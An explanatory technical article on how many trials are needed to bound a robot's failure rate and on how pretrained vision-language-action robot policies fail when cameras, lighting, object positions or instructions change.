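[2np̂ + z² ± z√(4np̂(1 − p̂) + z²)] / [2(n + z²)]

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Applied to the three lines of the robot's coverage map, it gives:

| Object and lighting | Misses | Observed miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle at dusk | 0 of 12 | 0% | 0% to 24% |
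| Bag in daylight | 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| Cushion in low sun | 6 of 48 | 12.5% | 5.9% to 24.7% |

The kettle has the best record and the cushion the worst, but the robot's true miss rate could be higher for the kettle.

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many trials. At an observed rate of 50%, where the interval is widest, Abuelsamen calculates that it takes 21 trials to narrow it to ±20 percentage points, 93 to reach ±10 and 381 to reach ±5.

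### Telling two policies apart

Makers often want to know whether a new version is better than the old one, which takes more runs than measuring either alone, because both results are uncertain. For two policies with success rates p₁ and p₂ and an average of p̄, each needs about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference between equally good policies to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of this size. To tell 60% from 70%, Gao and colleagues arrive at about 356 trials per policy. If the stopping robot misses 2% of red objects and a repair halves that, the same formula asks for about 2,300 runs of each version.

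Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of trials needed. Only the cases in which their results differ help to decide which is better, so a bag that both stop for, or both hit, doesn't count. Abuelsamen calculates that two policies need 93 separate trials each, or 186 in all, to distinguish a 50% pass rate from a 70% one. If they differ on 30% of the shared cases, 57 pairs are enough, which is 114 trials. If they differ on half of the cases, pairing doesn't reduce the number of trials. Testers seldom know this share beforehand, and Abuelsamen assumes the 30% because the papers in the survey don't report it.

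### Fifty objects, twenty times each

All these formulas apply only to independent runs. Suppose the testers buy 50 red objects and send the robot to each one 20 times. The 1,000 runs are not independent, because if the robot misses a red kettle the first time, it will probably miss it again. The later runs with the kettle therefore add little information.

Let r be the correlation between the results of two runs with the same object. It is 0 if the robot's result with an object on one run is no guide to the next, and 1 if the robot always does the same thing with the same object. Let v be the variance of a single run's result, which is p(1 − p), and let m be the number of runs per object. The total number of misses with one object then has a variance of mv + m(m − 1)rv, where the second part comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of related runs. The variance of the overall miss rate over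 n runs is therefore

v[1 + (m − 1)r] / n

With independent runs it would be v/n. The n related runs are thus worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones, which is the effective sample size. For 50 objects tried 20 times with r = 0.5, it is 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.5) = 1,000/10.5, or about 95. The testers could divide the same 1,000 runs in other ways:

| Objects | Runs per object | Effective sample at r = 0.5 |
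|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 95 |
| 200 | 5 | 333 |
| 500 | 2 | 667 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of objects divided by r. With 50 objects and an r of 0.5, even a million runs per object would give only as much information as 100 independent runs. A second run with each object is still useful because it shows whether a miss was a fluke and lets the testers estimate r. After that, testing a new object is nearly always more useful than repeating an old one.

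If none of the 1,000 runs is a miss, the testers can't estimate r, because the results didn't vary. They can still safely bound the miss rate by counting objects instead of runs. If none of 50 randomly chosen objects caused a miss in its 20 runs, then with 95% confidence fewer than 5.8% of such objects would cause a miss in 20 runs. The average miss rate per run can't be higher than that share, so it is also under 5.8%. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent would have given a bound of 0.3%.

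Like runs with the same object, runs in the same corridor, on the same afternoon or with the same operator may also succeed or fail together. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot episode of 1,000 steps is still one trial, and they recommend a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. For the 50 objects, a computer draws 50 of them at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the miss rate over all their runs. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of these rates form the interval. The method works only if there are some misses, because otherwise every draw would give a miss rate of 0%.

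*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong such correlations can be. AI coding agents wrote programs for simulated robot arms, and the researchers tested each program on ten held-out arrangements per task. On a task with gears, 68% of the first-attempt programs solved all ten. On a task with a USB-C plug, 84% of the programs the researchers kept after revisions solved either every arrangement or none. For such a program, ten tests reveal hardly more than one would. Trained networks may fail less uniformly than these written programs. The arrangements also differed mainly in where objects lay, so with different kinds of plug, more programs might have passed some tests and failed others.

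Few robotics papers test enough objects to support a general claim about new ones. Abuelsamen calculates that a test needs about 93 unseen objects for its average to be accurate within 10 percentage points. Seven of the 39 counts of unseen objects in that survey reach this number.

### One bad cell behind a good average

Suppose the robot stops for every red object except dark red ones at dusk, which it always hits. The testers run 40 cases for each of the 25 combinations of five shades and five lightings, 1,000 in all. The robot fails to stop 40 times, so its miss rate is 4%, with a Wilson interval of 3.0% to 5.4%. That accurately describes the average, but no single combination has a miss rate near 4%. The rate is 100% for dark red at dusk and 0% for the other 24 combinations.

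Breaking the results down by one factor at a time only partly solves this. The robot handles dark red objects well by day and bright red ones well at dusk, but only the table of combinations shows that. The miss rate is 20% for dark red objects across all lightings, and also 20% at dusk across all shades. Someone who saw only these two figures might conclude that the robot is rather poor both with dark objects and at dusk, and retrain it on both.

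*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) reports a real spread of this kind on 120 simulated tasks. The best policy tested, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 28.0% of trials overall, but in 65.7% on tasks that involve counting and 10.0% on tasks that depend on knowing how an object can be used. Someone who wanted a robot for either kind of task would learn little from the overall rate.

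The obvious remedy is to bound the miss rate separately in each cell. Showing that it is under 1% in all 25 cells takes 299 runs per cell with no misses, or 7,475 runs in total. At two minutes a run, that is more than ten days of nonstop driving, and it covers only two of the eight factors.

Requiring a robot to finish every cell without a miss can also reject good robots. Under this rule, a robot that misses at least 1% of the time in one cell has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a robot that misses only one red object in a thousand, equally in every cell, has a 0.06% chance of completing all 7,475 runs without a miss. To give such a robot a fair chance of passing, the makers have to allow some misses and do more runs.

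Looking at many cells separately also creates false alarms and false comfort. With 25 independent intervals, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 72%. This matters if the makers want to let the robot work only in the cells that look safe. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of cells, which raises the number of clean runs each cell needs from 299 to 619.

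Looking for bad cells first and measuring them afterwards takes fewer runs. Twenty runs in each of the 25 cells make 500 runs. These will expose any cell where the robot always fails, and they have an 88% chance of producing at least one miss in a given cell with a 10% miss rate. The testers then do a few hundred fresh runs in the two or three worst cells. They shouldn't reuse the first 20 runs from those cells, because the worst result out of 25 was probably due partly to bad luck, just as the best result out of 100 policies was due partly to good luck.

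### Stopping early

If the robot hits the first five red objects, the other 295 runs are unnecessary. But testers can't just stop whenever the results look convincing. If two policies are equally good and testers apply an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as it shows a difference, they will wrongly report a difference about 19% of the time.

Sequential tests allow for this. The classic one, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible miss rates. If the makers would accept a robot that misses 1% and reject one that misses 5%, the test works as follows:

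1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each correct stop, multiply the score by 0.95/0.99. After each miss, multiply it by 0.05/0.01, which is 5.
3. If the score falls to 1/19, accept the robot. If it rises to 19, reject it. Otherwise, do another run.

The score is how many times more probable the results are at a 5% miss rate than at 1%. The test has about a 5% chance of passing a robot that misses 5% of the time, and about the same chance of failing one that misses 1%. A robot with no misses passes after 72 runs, and each miss adds 40 more. Two misses in the first eight runs are enough to fail it. If the makers fixed the number of runs in advance, they would need 181, with up to four misses allowed, to keep both error probabilities about as low. A robot with a true miss rate of 1% needs about 110 runs on average, but one with a rate between 1% and 5% can take much longer.

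Gao and colleagues report that a sequential test for comparing two robot-arm policies reached decisions within 10 to 50 trials and cut the number of trials by up to 32%. Grading the results instead of marking them pass or fail saves more trials. As Abuelsamen describes, a sequential test on graded scores cut real trials by about 45%, and a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish took only 18 with a continuous score. A graded score uses more information, because a pass-or-fail test counts a policy that completes nine tenths of a task as a failure, just like one that never moves.

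The stopping robot could be graded on the distance left when it comes to rest. That would quickly show that one version brakes earlier than another. It is less useful for measuring how often the robot hits something, because a version that usually stops a metre away but occasionally doesn't brake at all could have the better average. Testers who end testing early can't report an ordinary Wilson interval, which assumes the number of runs was fixed in advance. They need a confidence sequence, a wider interval that stays valid whenever they stop.

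### Adding simulated runs

Simulated runs are cheap, but a simulator's kettle may reflect light differently from a real one. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. For the stopping robot, the method would work like this:

1. Draw a large number of cases at random from the conditions of interest, and build each one in the simulator.
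2. Run the policy on all of them in simulation.
3. Choose some of the same cases at random and run those in the real corridor too.
4. Add the average difference between the real and simulated results to the simulator's overall average.

Suppose the robot misses 4% of red objects in 2,000 simulated cases. The testers also run 100 of those cases in a real corridor, where the robot misses eight objects, compared with five in the simulator. The simulator understates the miss rate by three percentage points, so the estimated real miss rate is 4% + 3% = 7%.

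The combined estimate is more precise than one from the 100 real runs alone only if the simulated and real results agree closely enough case by case. If the five simulated misses are all among the eight real ones, the differences have a variance of 0.029, compared with 0.074 for the real results. The combined estimate is then about as precise as one from more than 200 real runs. Badithela and colleagues found a much smaller saving, about 20% to 25% of the real trials, in their experiments with two kinds of robot-arm policy.

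According to Abuelsamen, combining simulated and real results helps only if the differences between them vary less than the real results do. The same survey cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 trials in simulation and in 47 of 50 on the real arm. Even if all six simulated successes matched real ones, the differences would have a variance of 0.148, against 0.056 for the real results, so adding that simulator would make the estimate worse. A high correlation between simulated and real rankings of several policies isn't enough, because the method depends on agreement in individual cases.

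Badithela and colleagues also describe a case where simulation differed too much from reality for the simulated runs to help. To guard against this, one version of their method allots three quarters of the permitted 5% error to the combined estimate and the rest to the real trials alone. The makers of the stopping robot could run about 30 pairs and calculate the two variances before paying anyone to model the whole hospital.

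### What audits have found in robotics papers

Robotics researchers often publish too little data for these calculations. Abuelsamen reviewed 113 papers that train or test policies for multi-fingered hands. Only 70 state how many trials a reported rate is based on, and 19 of the papers with real-robot experiments never give a number. Among papers that give the number of real-robot trials per task or condition, the most common number is ten. A perfect score on ten trials gives a lower bound of 69% on the true success rate. Even with 20 trials each, two methods whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points are statistically indistinguishable.

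Abuelsamen's survey relied on a language model to read the papers, with later checks of the main fields. The survey can't distinguish a paper that omits a number from one where this process missed it, so its counts of good practice are lower bounds. The most common trial count is based only on papers that report one, so missed numbers are unlikely to explain why it is so small.

Gao and colleagues cite an audit with a similar result for LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms, where trials are easy to run. It found that many of the improvements papers had reported were not statistically significant. As Gao and colleagues note, this doesn't show that the methods are equally good. There may have been too few trials to tell them apart.

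Better practice is feasible, at least for a company with a product to release. For each task, Abuelsamen proposes 57 matched pairs of trials to compare two policies, plus 100 trials of each policy on unseen objects. For two policies and three tasks, that makes 942 real trials, or about 16 hours at a minute each, not counting repairs and scoring. The survey also describes an automated test station for a simpler robot arm that completed about 850 trials in 24 hours with three human interventions. Nobody has yet carried out the whole proposal, and Abuelsamen derived its numbers from calculations like those above, not from experience with robot hands.

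### Where counting becomes impractical

A few hundred runs can support a claim of one miss in a hundred. For rarer failures the 3/n rule becomes a serious obstacle. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, worked this out for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. On American roads, about 1.09 people died in crashes for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

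3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. With 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, this takes about twelve and a half years.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. The uncertainty in a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count. To get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, because 1.96/√96 is 0.2. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same 100 cars. Less serious crashes are much more common, so driverless fleets can drive enough miles to assess the rates of those crashes far sooner.

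The stopping robot has the same problem if its makers want to promise fewer than one miss in a million encounters. They would need three million clean runs, which at two minutes each would take one robot more than eleven years. A simulator could do the runs faster, but at this level its own errors matter more than the number of runs. If it leaves out something that causes one real miss in 100,000 encounters, three million clean simulated runs will not reveal it. And if the makers retrain the robot in the meantime, they have to start the count again.

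### The conditions behind every bound

These calculations apply only to the distribution the test cases were drawn from, meaning the possible cases and the chance of drawing each one. If the testers draw 300 cases at random from the 176,000 valid combinations in their table and the robot passes them all, then by these calculations it fails fewer than 1% of cases drawn from that table in the same way. If they choose the 300 cases by hand, the calculation doesn't apply, because the cases weren't drawn from a distribution. A covering array is good for finding faults, but its runs are not a random sample of the situations the robot meets in daily use.

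Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of distribution can matter. In one of their tasks, a simulated arm had to drop two syringes into a disposal box. On six of the ten held-out layouts, the tray was within or close to the range of positions covered by training and validation, and 58% of the first-attempt programs placed the first syringe. On the other four, the tray was further out, and the rate fell to 26%. A tester with only the first six layouts could have repeated them thousands of times and obtained a very narrow interval for the success rate, but it would have been wrong for the other four.

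The makers can at least calculate how much an untested part of the robot's work might add. Let b be the bound from the tests and q the share of real encounters that fall outside the tested distribution. If nothing is known about those encounters, the robot might miss all of them, so its miss rate in use could be as high as

(1 − q) × b + q

With 300 clean stops in ordinary light, b is 1%. If one encounter in ten happens at dusk or in low sun, the limit is 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%. Even with 30,000 clean stops in ordinary light, the limit is still about 10.0%. To lower it much further, the makers have to test the robot at dusk and in low sun or stop it from working then.

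## What varied tests have found in today's robot policies

The agents that learned proxy cues in mazes and platform games were small and trained from scratch. Since 2025, several teams have run similar tests on large pretrained robot policies, usually by changing one factor at a time. Many policies that had passed nearly every standard test failed most of the modified versions. The newest policies do much better. Researchers disagree about what caused the failures.

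### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model starts as a model of pictures and text that can answer questions about a photograph. Its developers then train it on recorded robot runs until it outputs movements. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, describe how this works in OpenVLA:

1. Two image networks turn the camera picture into lists of numbers.
2. A small network converts these lists into the form in which the language model represents words.
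3. A language model with seven billion parameters reads the picture and the instruction together.
4. It outputs a movement as a series of tokens, the units in which it would normally write text. The developers divided each dimension of movement into 256 steps and gave each step one of the 256 tokens that the model used least.

Other policies, such as π0, use a smaller network to produce continuous movements as the last step. OpenVLA learned from more than 970,000 recorded runs on various robots. Before using such a policy on a particular arm, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of demonstrations of the tasks it will perform.

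Researchers commonly test a trained policy on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 trials per task. The score is the percentage of trials in which the arm completes the task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions change, by amounts too small to see. LIBERO is therefore an in-distribution test, and the best policies now score over 98%.

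### One factor at a time

Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 variants of the LIBERO tasks and ran ten policies on them. Each variant changed one of seven factors: the position of the external camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the image quality or the layout of the objects. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Standard test | Camera | Arm's start | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
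|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all tasks at once | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
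| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Average drop in points | | 62 | 60 | 25 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 |

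Moving the camera or starting the arm in a different pose hurt performance the most. The averages are only a rough guide, because half of the ten policies are versions of OpenVLA. The changes also differed in size. Some doubled the camera's distance or swung it around the scene by tens of degrees, which a person would certainly notice, though Fei and colleagues call the changes modest.

A second camera on the arm's wrist helped a good deal. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of trials with the external camera moved, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external view, three policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of trials. This may explain why lighting seemed to matter so little to some policies, since the close-up view changes less when the light does. But the benefit depends on the wrist camera staying in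 place. In RoboLab, where Yang and colleagues moved each camera in turn, π0.5 succeeded in 85% of trials with the external camera moved and 60% with the wrist camera moved.

The layout tests combined two different changes, adding unfamiliar objects to the scene and moving the target. The added objects barely affected five of the policies, but moving the target sharply lowered their success. Those policies could evidently ignore clutter, but had partly learned where the target usually was.

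Changing two factors at once lowered success more than the separate results would suggest. If one change leaves 60% of the successes and another leaves 40%, the two together should leave 24% if they act independently. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times on each pair of changes and found that the combined result was consistently below this product. Testing each factor separately and multiplying the results would have made the policy look more robust than it was. This is some evidence that covering arrays are useful for learned policies too.

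A policy with a perfect score on standard tasks can still fail often when those tasks are changed. *RoboSeed*, a 2026 evaluation of several robot models, reports a policy that succeeded in all 500 trials on one group of LIBERO tasks. If those trials were independent, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate on the standard tasks below 0.6%. On changed versions of the same tasks, it failed in 16.6% of 2,518 trials.

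### What the arms did with the instruction

Rewording the instruction lowered the ten policies' success rates by only 25 points on average. The policies may have handled the new wording correctly, or they may not have been using the instruction much. To find out, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the tasks that involve picking out an object, and dropped substantially only on the longest tasks.

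They then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. A policy trained to pick up the alphabet soup in that scene might now be told to pick up the tomato sauce. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the arm usually still carried out the old task. For example, when it was told to pick up the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup.

Zhou and colleagues found the same thing with other changes. They replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup. The arm was still told to fetch the dressing, but it put the soup in the basket. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm closed its gripper on empty air. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". Perhaps a robot should do nothing when given a meaningless instruction, but the original specification doesn't say so. Putting the soup in the basket is a clearer failure,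 and it resembles goal misgeneralisation because the arm reached, grasped and placed competently, but with the wrong object.

Some policies that had scored over 90% on the standard test scored 0.0% when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects or changed the task. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the target was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. The newer π0.5 still sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4 units. On one group of tasks with moved objects, it succeeded in 38% of trials and the other two in none. This difference did not show up on the standard test, where all three did well.

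### Where the shortcuts come from

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, cite evidence that even a million recorded robot runs don't prevent such mistakes. An earlier paper, *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Policies*, considers visual, semantic and behavioural changes. By their account, it suggests that training on large collections of runs does little for generalisation. Policies still struggled with new viewpoints, wordings and object positions.

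Xing and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, has over a million runs, but it consists of many smaller datasets that different laboratories recorded separately. Of its 182,158 distinct tasks, only 165 occur in more than one dataset, and only 3.7% of dataset pairs share a task. The images in different datasets also hardly overlap. A policy can therefore use the background or camera angle to identify the laboratory and narrow down the task. In one simulated test, three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset, but all three picked up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in another.

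A formula makes the point more exact. Let u be what ought to determine the action, such as the object and the instruction, and let v be something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. Xing and colleagues measure how much each gives away about the other by

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u; v) / [H(u) + H(v)]

where I(u; v) is the information that u and v share, and H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits. For two datasets of equal size with no objects or viewpoints in common, this becomes

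Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two datasets. If each dataset has one object and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint gives away the object completely. If each has four equally common objects and four equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, C is 8 and the measure falls to a third.

More variety within each dataset therefore weakens the link but doesn't remove it. In both examples u and v still share one bit, because you can still tell from the viewpoint which dataset a picture belongs to. The datasets must have something in common to remove that bit. If both show the same objects equally often, the viewpoint gives no information about the object and the measure is zero.

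Adding variety to the training data can even do harm. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint, and the policy's success with new pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. The makers of the stopping robot could easily make the same mistake by filming each new red object in a different new corridor.

### The banana, the watermelon and the third object

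Xing and colleagues then tested π0 on a real arm. They fine-tuned it on 20 demonstrations of putting a banana on a plate, all filmed by the left camera with a yellow tablecloth, and 20 of doing the same with a watermelon, all filmed by the right camera with no tablecloth. In the test, both fruits lay on the table, and the instruction named the one that had not been demonstrated in that scene. People scored each trial from video, giving 1 point if the arm clearly went for the fruit that had been demonstrated in that scene, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction. The average score was 0.8.

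To fix this, they edited the training pictures. A program cut each fruit out of its scene, filled in the background, pasted the other fruit in its place, and added the original fruit elsewhere as a distraction. After fine-tuning on the edited pictures, the average score was about a quarter.

In a similar test with two bags, the left camera had filmed every demonstration with a tissue bag and the right camera every demonstration with a snack bag, although both bags were always on the table. With the cameras swapped, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials and had a shortcut score of 0.6. Xing and colleagues then added demonstrations of a third task, putting paper in a basket, filmed by both cameras. Success rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to 0. Artificially generated views from the other camera also helped, giving 55% success and a shortcut score of 0.15. These percentages are imprecise because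 each condition had only ten trials, but the improvement from 20% to 75% is too large to attribute to chance.

The third task is the more interesting fix because its data never showed either bag from the other camera, yet it apparently taught the policy that the camera doesn't determine the task. These experiments also come close to the direct test of pretraining that the maze studies couldn't provide. π0 learned the proxy despite its broad pretraining, and a small amount of well-chosen data largely corrected the problem.

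### New objects and harder tasks

The changed versions of LIBERO start from tasks that the policy has practised. In MESA, Wilcox and colleagues also test new objects and new combinations of tasks, with one-armed and two-armed robots. The table gives success rates in percent for two fine-tuned policies and GPT-6.1-Sol, a general language model that controlled the robot through software commands without training on these tasks.

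| What is new in the test | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms | GR00T N1.6, two arms | GPT-6.1-Sol, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the surrounding objects | 62.8 | 68.7 | 47.0 | 41.2 |
| Positions, or which arm must act | 68.6 | 70.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| Another example of a familiar object | 55.4 | 48.1 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Combination of familiar steps | 46.7 | 37.5 | 22.1 | 34.7 |
| Kind of object | 26.4 | 18.6 | 26.1 | 52.4 |
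| Average | 52.0 | 48.7 | 35.6 | 42.8 |

Moving the objects generally lowered success when Wilcox and colleagues compared matching tasks with and without the change. That drop doesn't appear in the rows here, which contain different tasks.

New kinds of object were the hardest for the fine-tuned policies. To see why, Wilcox and colleagues calculated a language-following rate,

L = S / (S + D)

where S is how often the arm completed the right task and D how often it completed another possible task in the scene. For the one-armed π0.5, L was 87.6% in the first row and 44.1% with new kinds of object. Together with the success rates, this means that it completed a wrong task in roughly 9% of trials in the first case and 33% in the second. With unfamiliar objects, then, it completed the wrong task more often than the right one.

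GPT-6.1-Sol's highest score was on new kinds of object. It was poor at passing things from one arm to the other and at opening things, so its advantage was in recognising what the instruction referred to. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned policies lose some of this ability when they learn to move. GR00T N1.6, whose developers kept its picture-and-language part fixed, followed instructions about new kinds of object better than the other fine-tuned policies on two-armed robots.

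In RoboLab, Yang and colleagues tested pretrained policies fine-tuned only on DROID, a collection of real-robot runs, and not on simulated tasks. π0.5 scored 28.0% overall and succeeded in 23.8% of trials on tasks that depend on colour. With vaguer instructions, its overall score fell to 15.3%. Scoring by final result also hid some mistakes. In one run scored as a success, the arm put an orange in the bin without being told to.

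On two easy tasks with a banana, π0.5 still usually succeeded when only one factor changed. It succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials under different lighting, 85% with new backgrounds and 95% with objects up to 20 centimetres from their usual place, but only 62.5% at 30 centimetres. π0, fine-tuned on the same real runs, succeeded in 6.7% of trials with coloured light and in none with strong shadows. The difference may come from π0.5's more varied pretraining, its design or both.

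The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, describes 44 longer tasks. The training runs take place in a simulated green-screen booth, which the tests never use. The best of four fine-tuned policies succeeded in 53.9% of trials under familiar conditions and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones. In one task, which resembles the stopping robot's, the arm sorts red, blue, green and yellow objects onto paper of the same colour. The tests vary the objects, the table and the light, so the policy cannot rely on shape or position.

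### Does a simulated score predict a real one?

Nearly all of these results come from simulators, so their value depends partly on how well simulated scores match real ones. Researchers often compare simulated scores with those from RoboArena, where people watch two policies run on a real robot, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. RoboArena uses these votes to give each policy a rating, similar to a chess rating.

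RoboLab ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, though the scores matched less closely, with a correlation of 0.68. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a simulator that ranked them at random would have a 4% chance of matching. MESA's two-armed tests also gave the same order as RoboArena, for five policies, but its one-armed tests swapped two of four. X2Real first matched the simulated arm's movements to the real arm's within millimetres. It reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a model trained only on real data, which means the simulated scores account for about 71% of the variation in the real ones.

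These figures are encouraging for choosing between policies, but much less useful for predicting how often a particular policy will fail. Wilcox and colleagues took policies trained on real data and ran them in MESA without fine-tuning, and the success rates were too low even to rank the policies. The policy mentioned earlier succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials but 47 of 50 real ones. In both cases the policies did worse in simulation than they would on a real robot, but an easy simulator could just as well make them look better.

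These comparisons also don't show that a factor matters as much in reality as in simulation. A simulator could rank every policy correctly and still exaggerate the effect of a moved camera. Wilcox and colleagues list this as an open question. To settle it for their own robot, the makers of the stopping robot would have to repeat some of the worst simulated cases in a real corridor.

### Memorisation, or narrow training data?

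Zhou and colleagues conclude that scores above 90% on LIBERO mostly reflect rote memorisation. The best evidence for this is that the gripper closed on empty air, because a policy that had looked for the bottle would have been unlikely to move the gripper there.

Others blame how developers trained these policies for the test. If the bottle is always in the same place and each scene has only one task, a policy can fit its fine-tuning data without locating the bottle or using the instruction. Wilcox and colleagues criticise the changed versions of LIBERO for keeping training data that encourages overfitting. They argue that every current policy therefore scores near zero, which makes the tests useless for comparing policies.

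That last complaint no longer fits LIBERO-Plus. In 2025 the highest total on its final set was 69.6% without extra training on varied data. The policy in RoboSeed reached 80.0%, also without such training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own policy and 85.7% for π0.5. Its policy succeeded in 96.2% of trials with a changed starting pose, compared with about 50% at most for the policies in the 2025 table. Policies still have trouble with moved cameras and large rearrangements of the scene. These totals understate how often the policies would cope with an ordinary change, because Fei and colleagues removed many of the variants that most policies solved.

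The best direct evidence for the reply comes from Fei and colleagues themselves. They trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 runs with varied scenes, and its overall success rate rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The policy became robust mainly to the kinds of change included in those runs. With a moved camera, success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, though this was a fairly easy generalisation because the runs included camera angles only 5 degrees from those in the test. The runs did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success on tests that did vary it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

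The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* makes a stronger claim for broad training, but argues that adding data from many robots doesn't help until the same physical movement has the same numbers in every dataset. Its developers therefore converted all movements to one format, measured from the camera's point of view, before training. They report that the policy does substantially better than π0.5 under unfamiliar conditions, including LIBERO-Plus. It also came first in a contest on real robots, scoring 20% above the next best. They found that standard tests often can't distinguish policies with and without large-scale robot pretraining, which would explain why these gains went unnoticed for so long.

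It is harder to tell which part of the recipe caused the improvement, since the data, the format and the training method all changed together. More controlled comparisons give mixed results. Wilcox and colleagues compared π0 with a policy of the same design that had no robot pretraining. Pretraining raised the average from 22.8% to 31.7% on one-arm tasks, but on two-arm tasks the average was 29.6% with pretraining and 30.4% without. Adding demonstrations of 736 further tasks to the fine-tuning data gave no consistent improvement, and π0's success with new kinds of object fell from 11.6% to 8.7%. But π0.5 did better with ten demonstrations per task than π0 did with a hundred, so something in π0.5's pretraining clearly helped. ΔWAM's policy got the best of the LIBERO-Plus scores above without large-scale robot pretraining.

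The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Fine-tuning on narrow data encourages memorisation, and the 2025 policies did memorise. The later results show that developers can prevent much of it, so such policies need not always fail this way. But those results don't show that a large pretrained policy is safe to fine-tune on narrow data. After Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on such data, it reached for the wrong fruit.

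### What to expect of the stopping robot

Suppose the makers fine-tune a pretrained policy on their drives towards red balls beside the fire door. The banana experiment suggests that the policy may well learn to stop at the door, even if its pretraining included thousands of pictures of red things. To prevent this, the makers should film some of the same objects in several corridors and drive past green objects beside the fire door. The third-task experiment suggests that even a few shared cases could help a lot, which matters to a small company that can't film every object everywhere.

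Their tests should include changes to the camera's height and tilt, which the list of eight factors left out. Moved cameras were among the worst problems for robot arms, and a knee-high robot that carries parcels will get knocked, which can shift its camera. The effect may be smaller for a robot that only has to stop, since it doesn't need to place a gripper within a centimetre. But it still has to judge a distance of 0.3 metres, and a tilted camera makes things look nearer or farther than they are.

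Lighting could matter more than the results for the best arms suggest, because those arms had a second camera to fall back on. The stopping robot has only one camera. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which use only an external camera, lost between 50 and 72 points when the light changed. Fei and colleagues' lighting changes included coloured light, which is also the problem with the red exit lamp.

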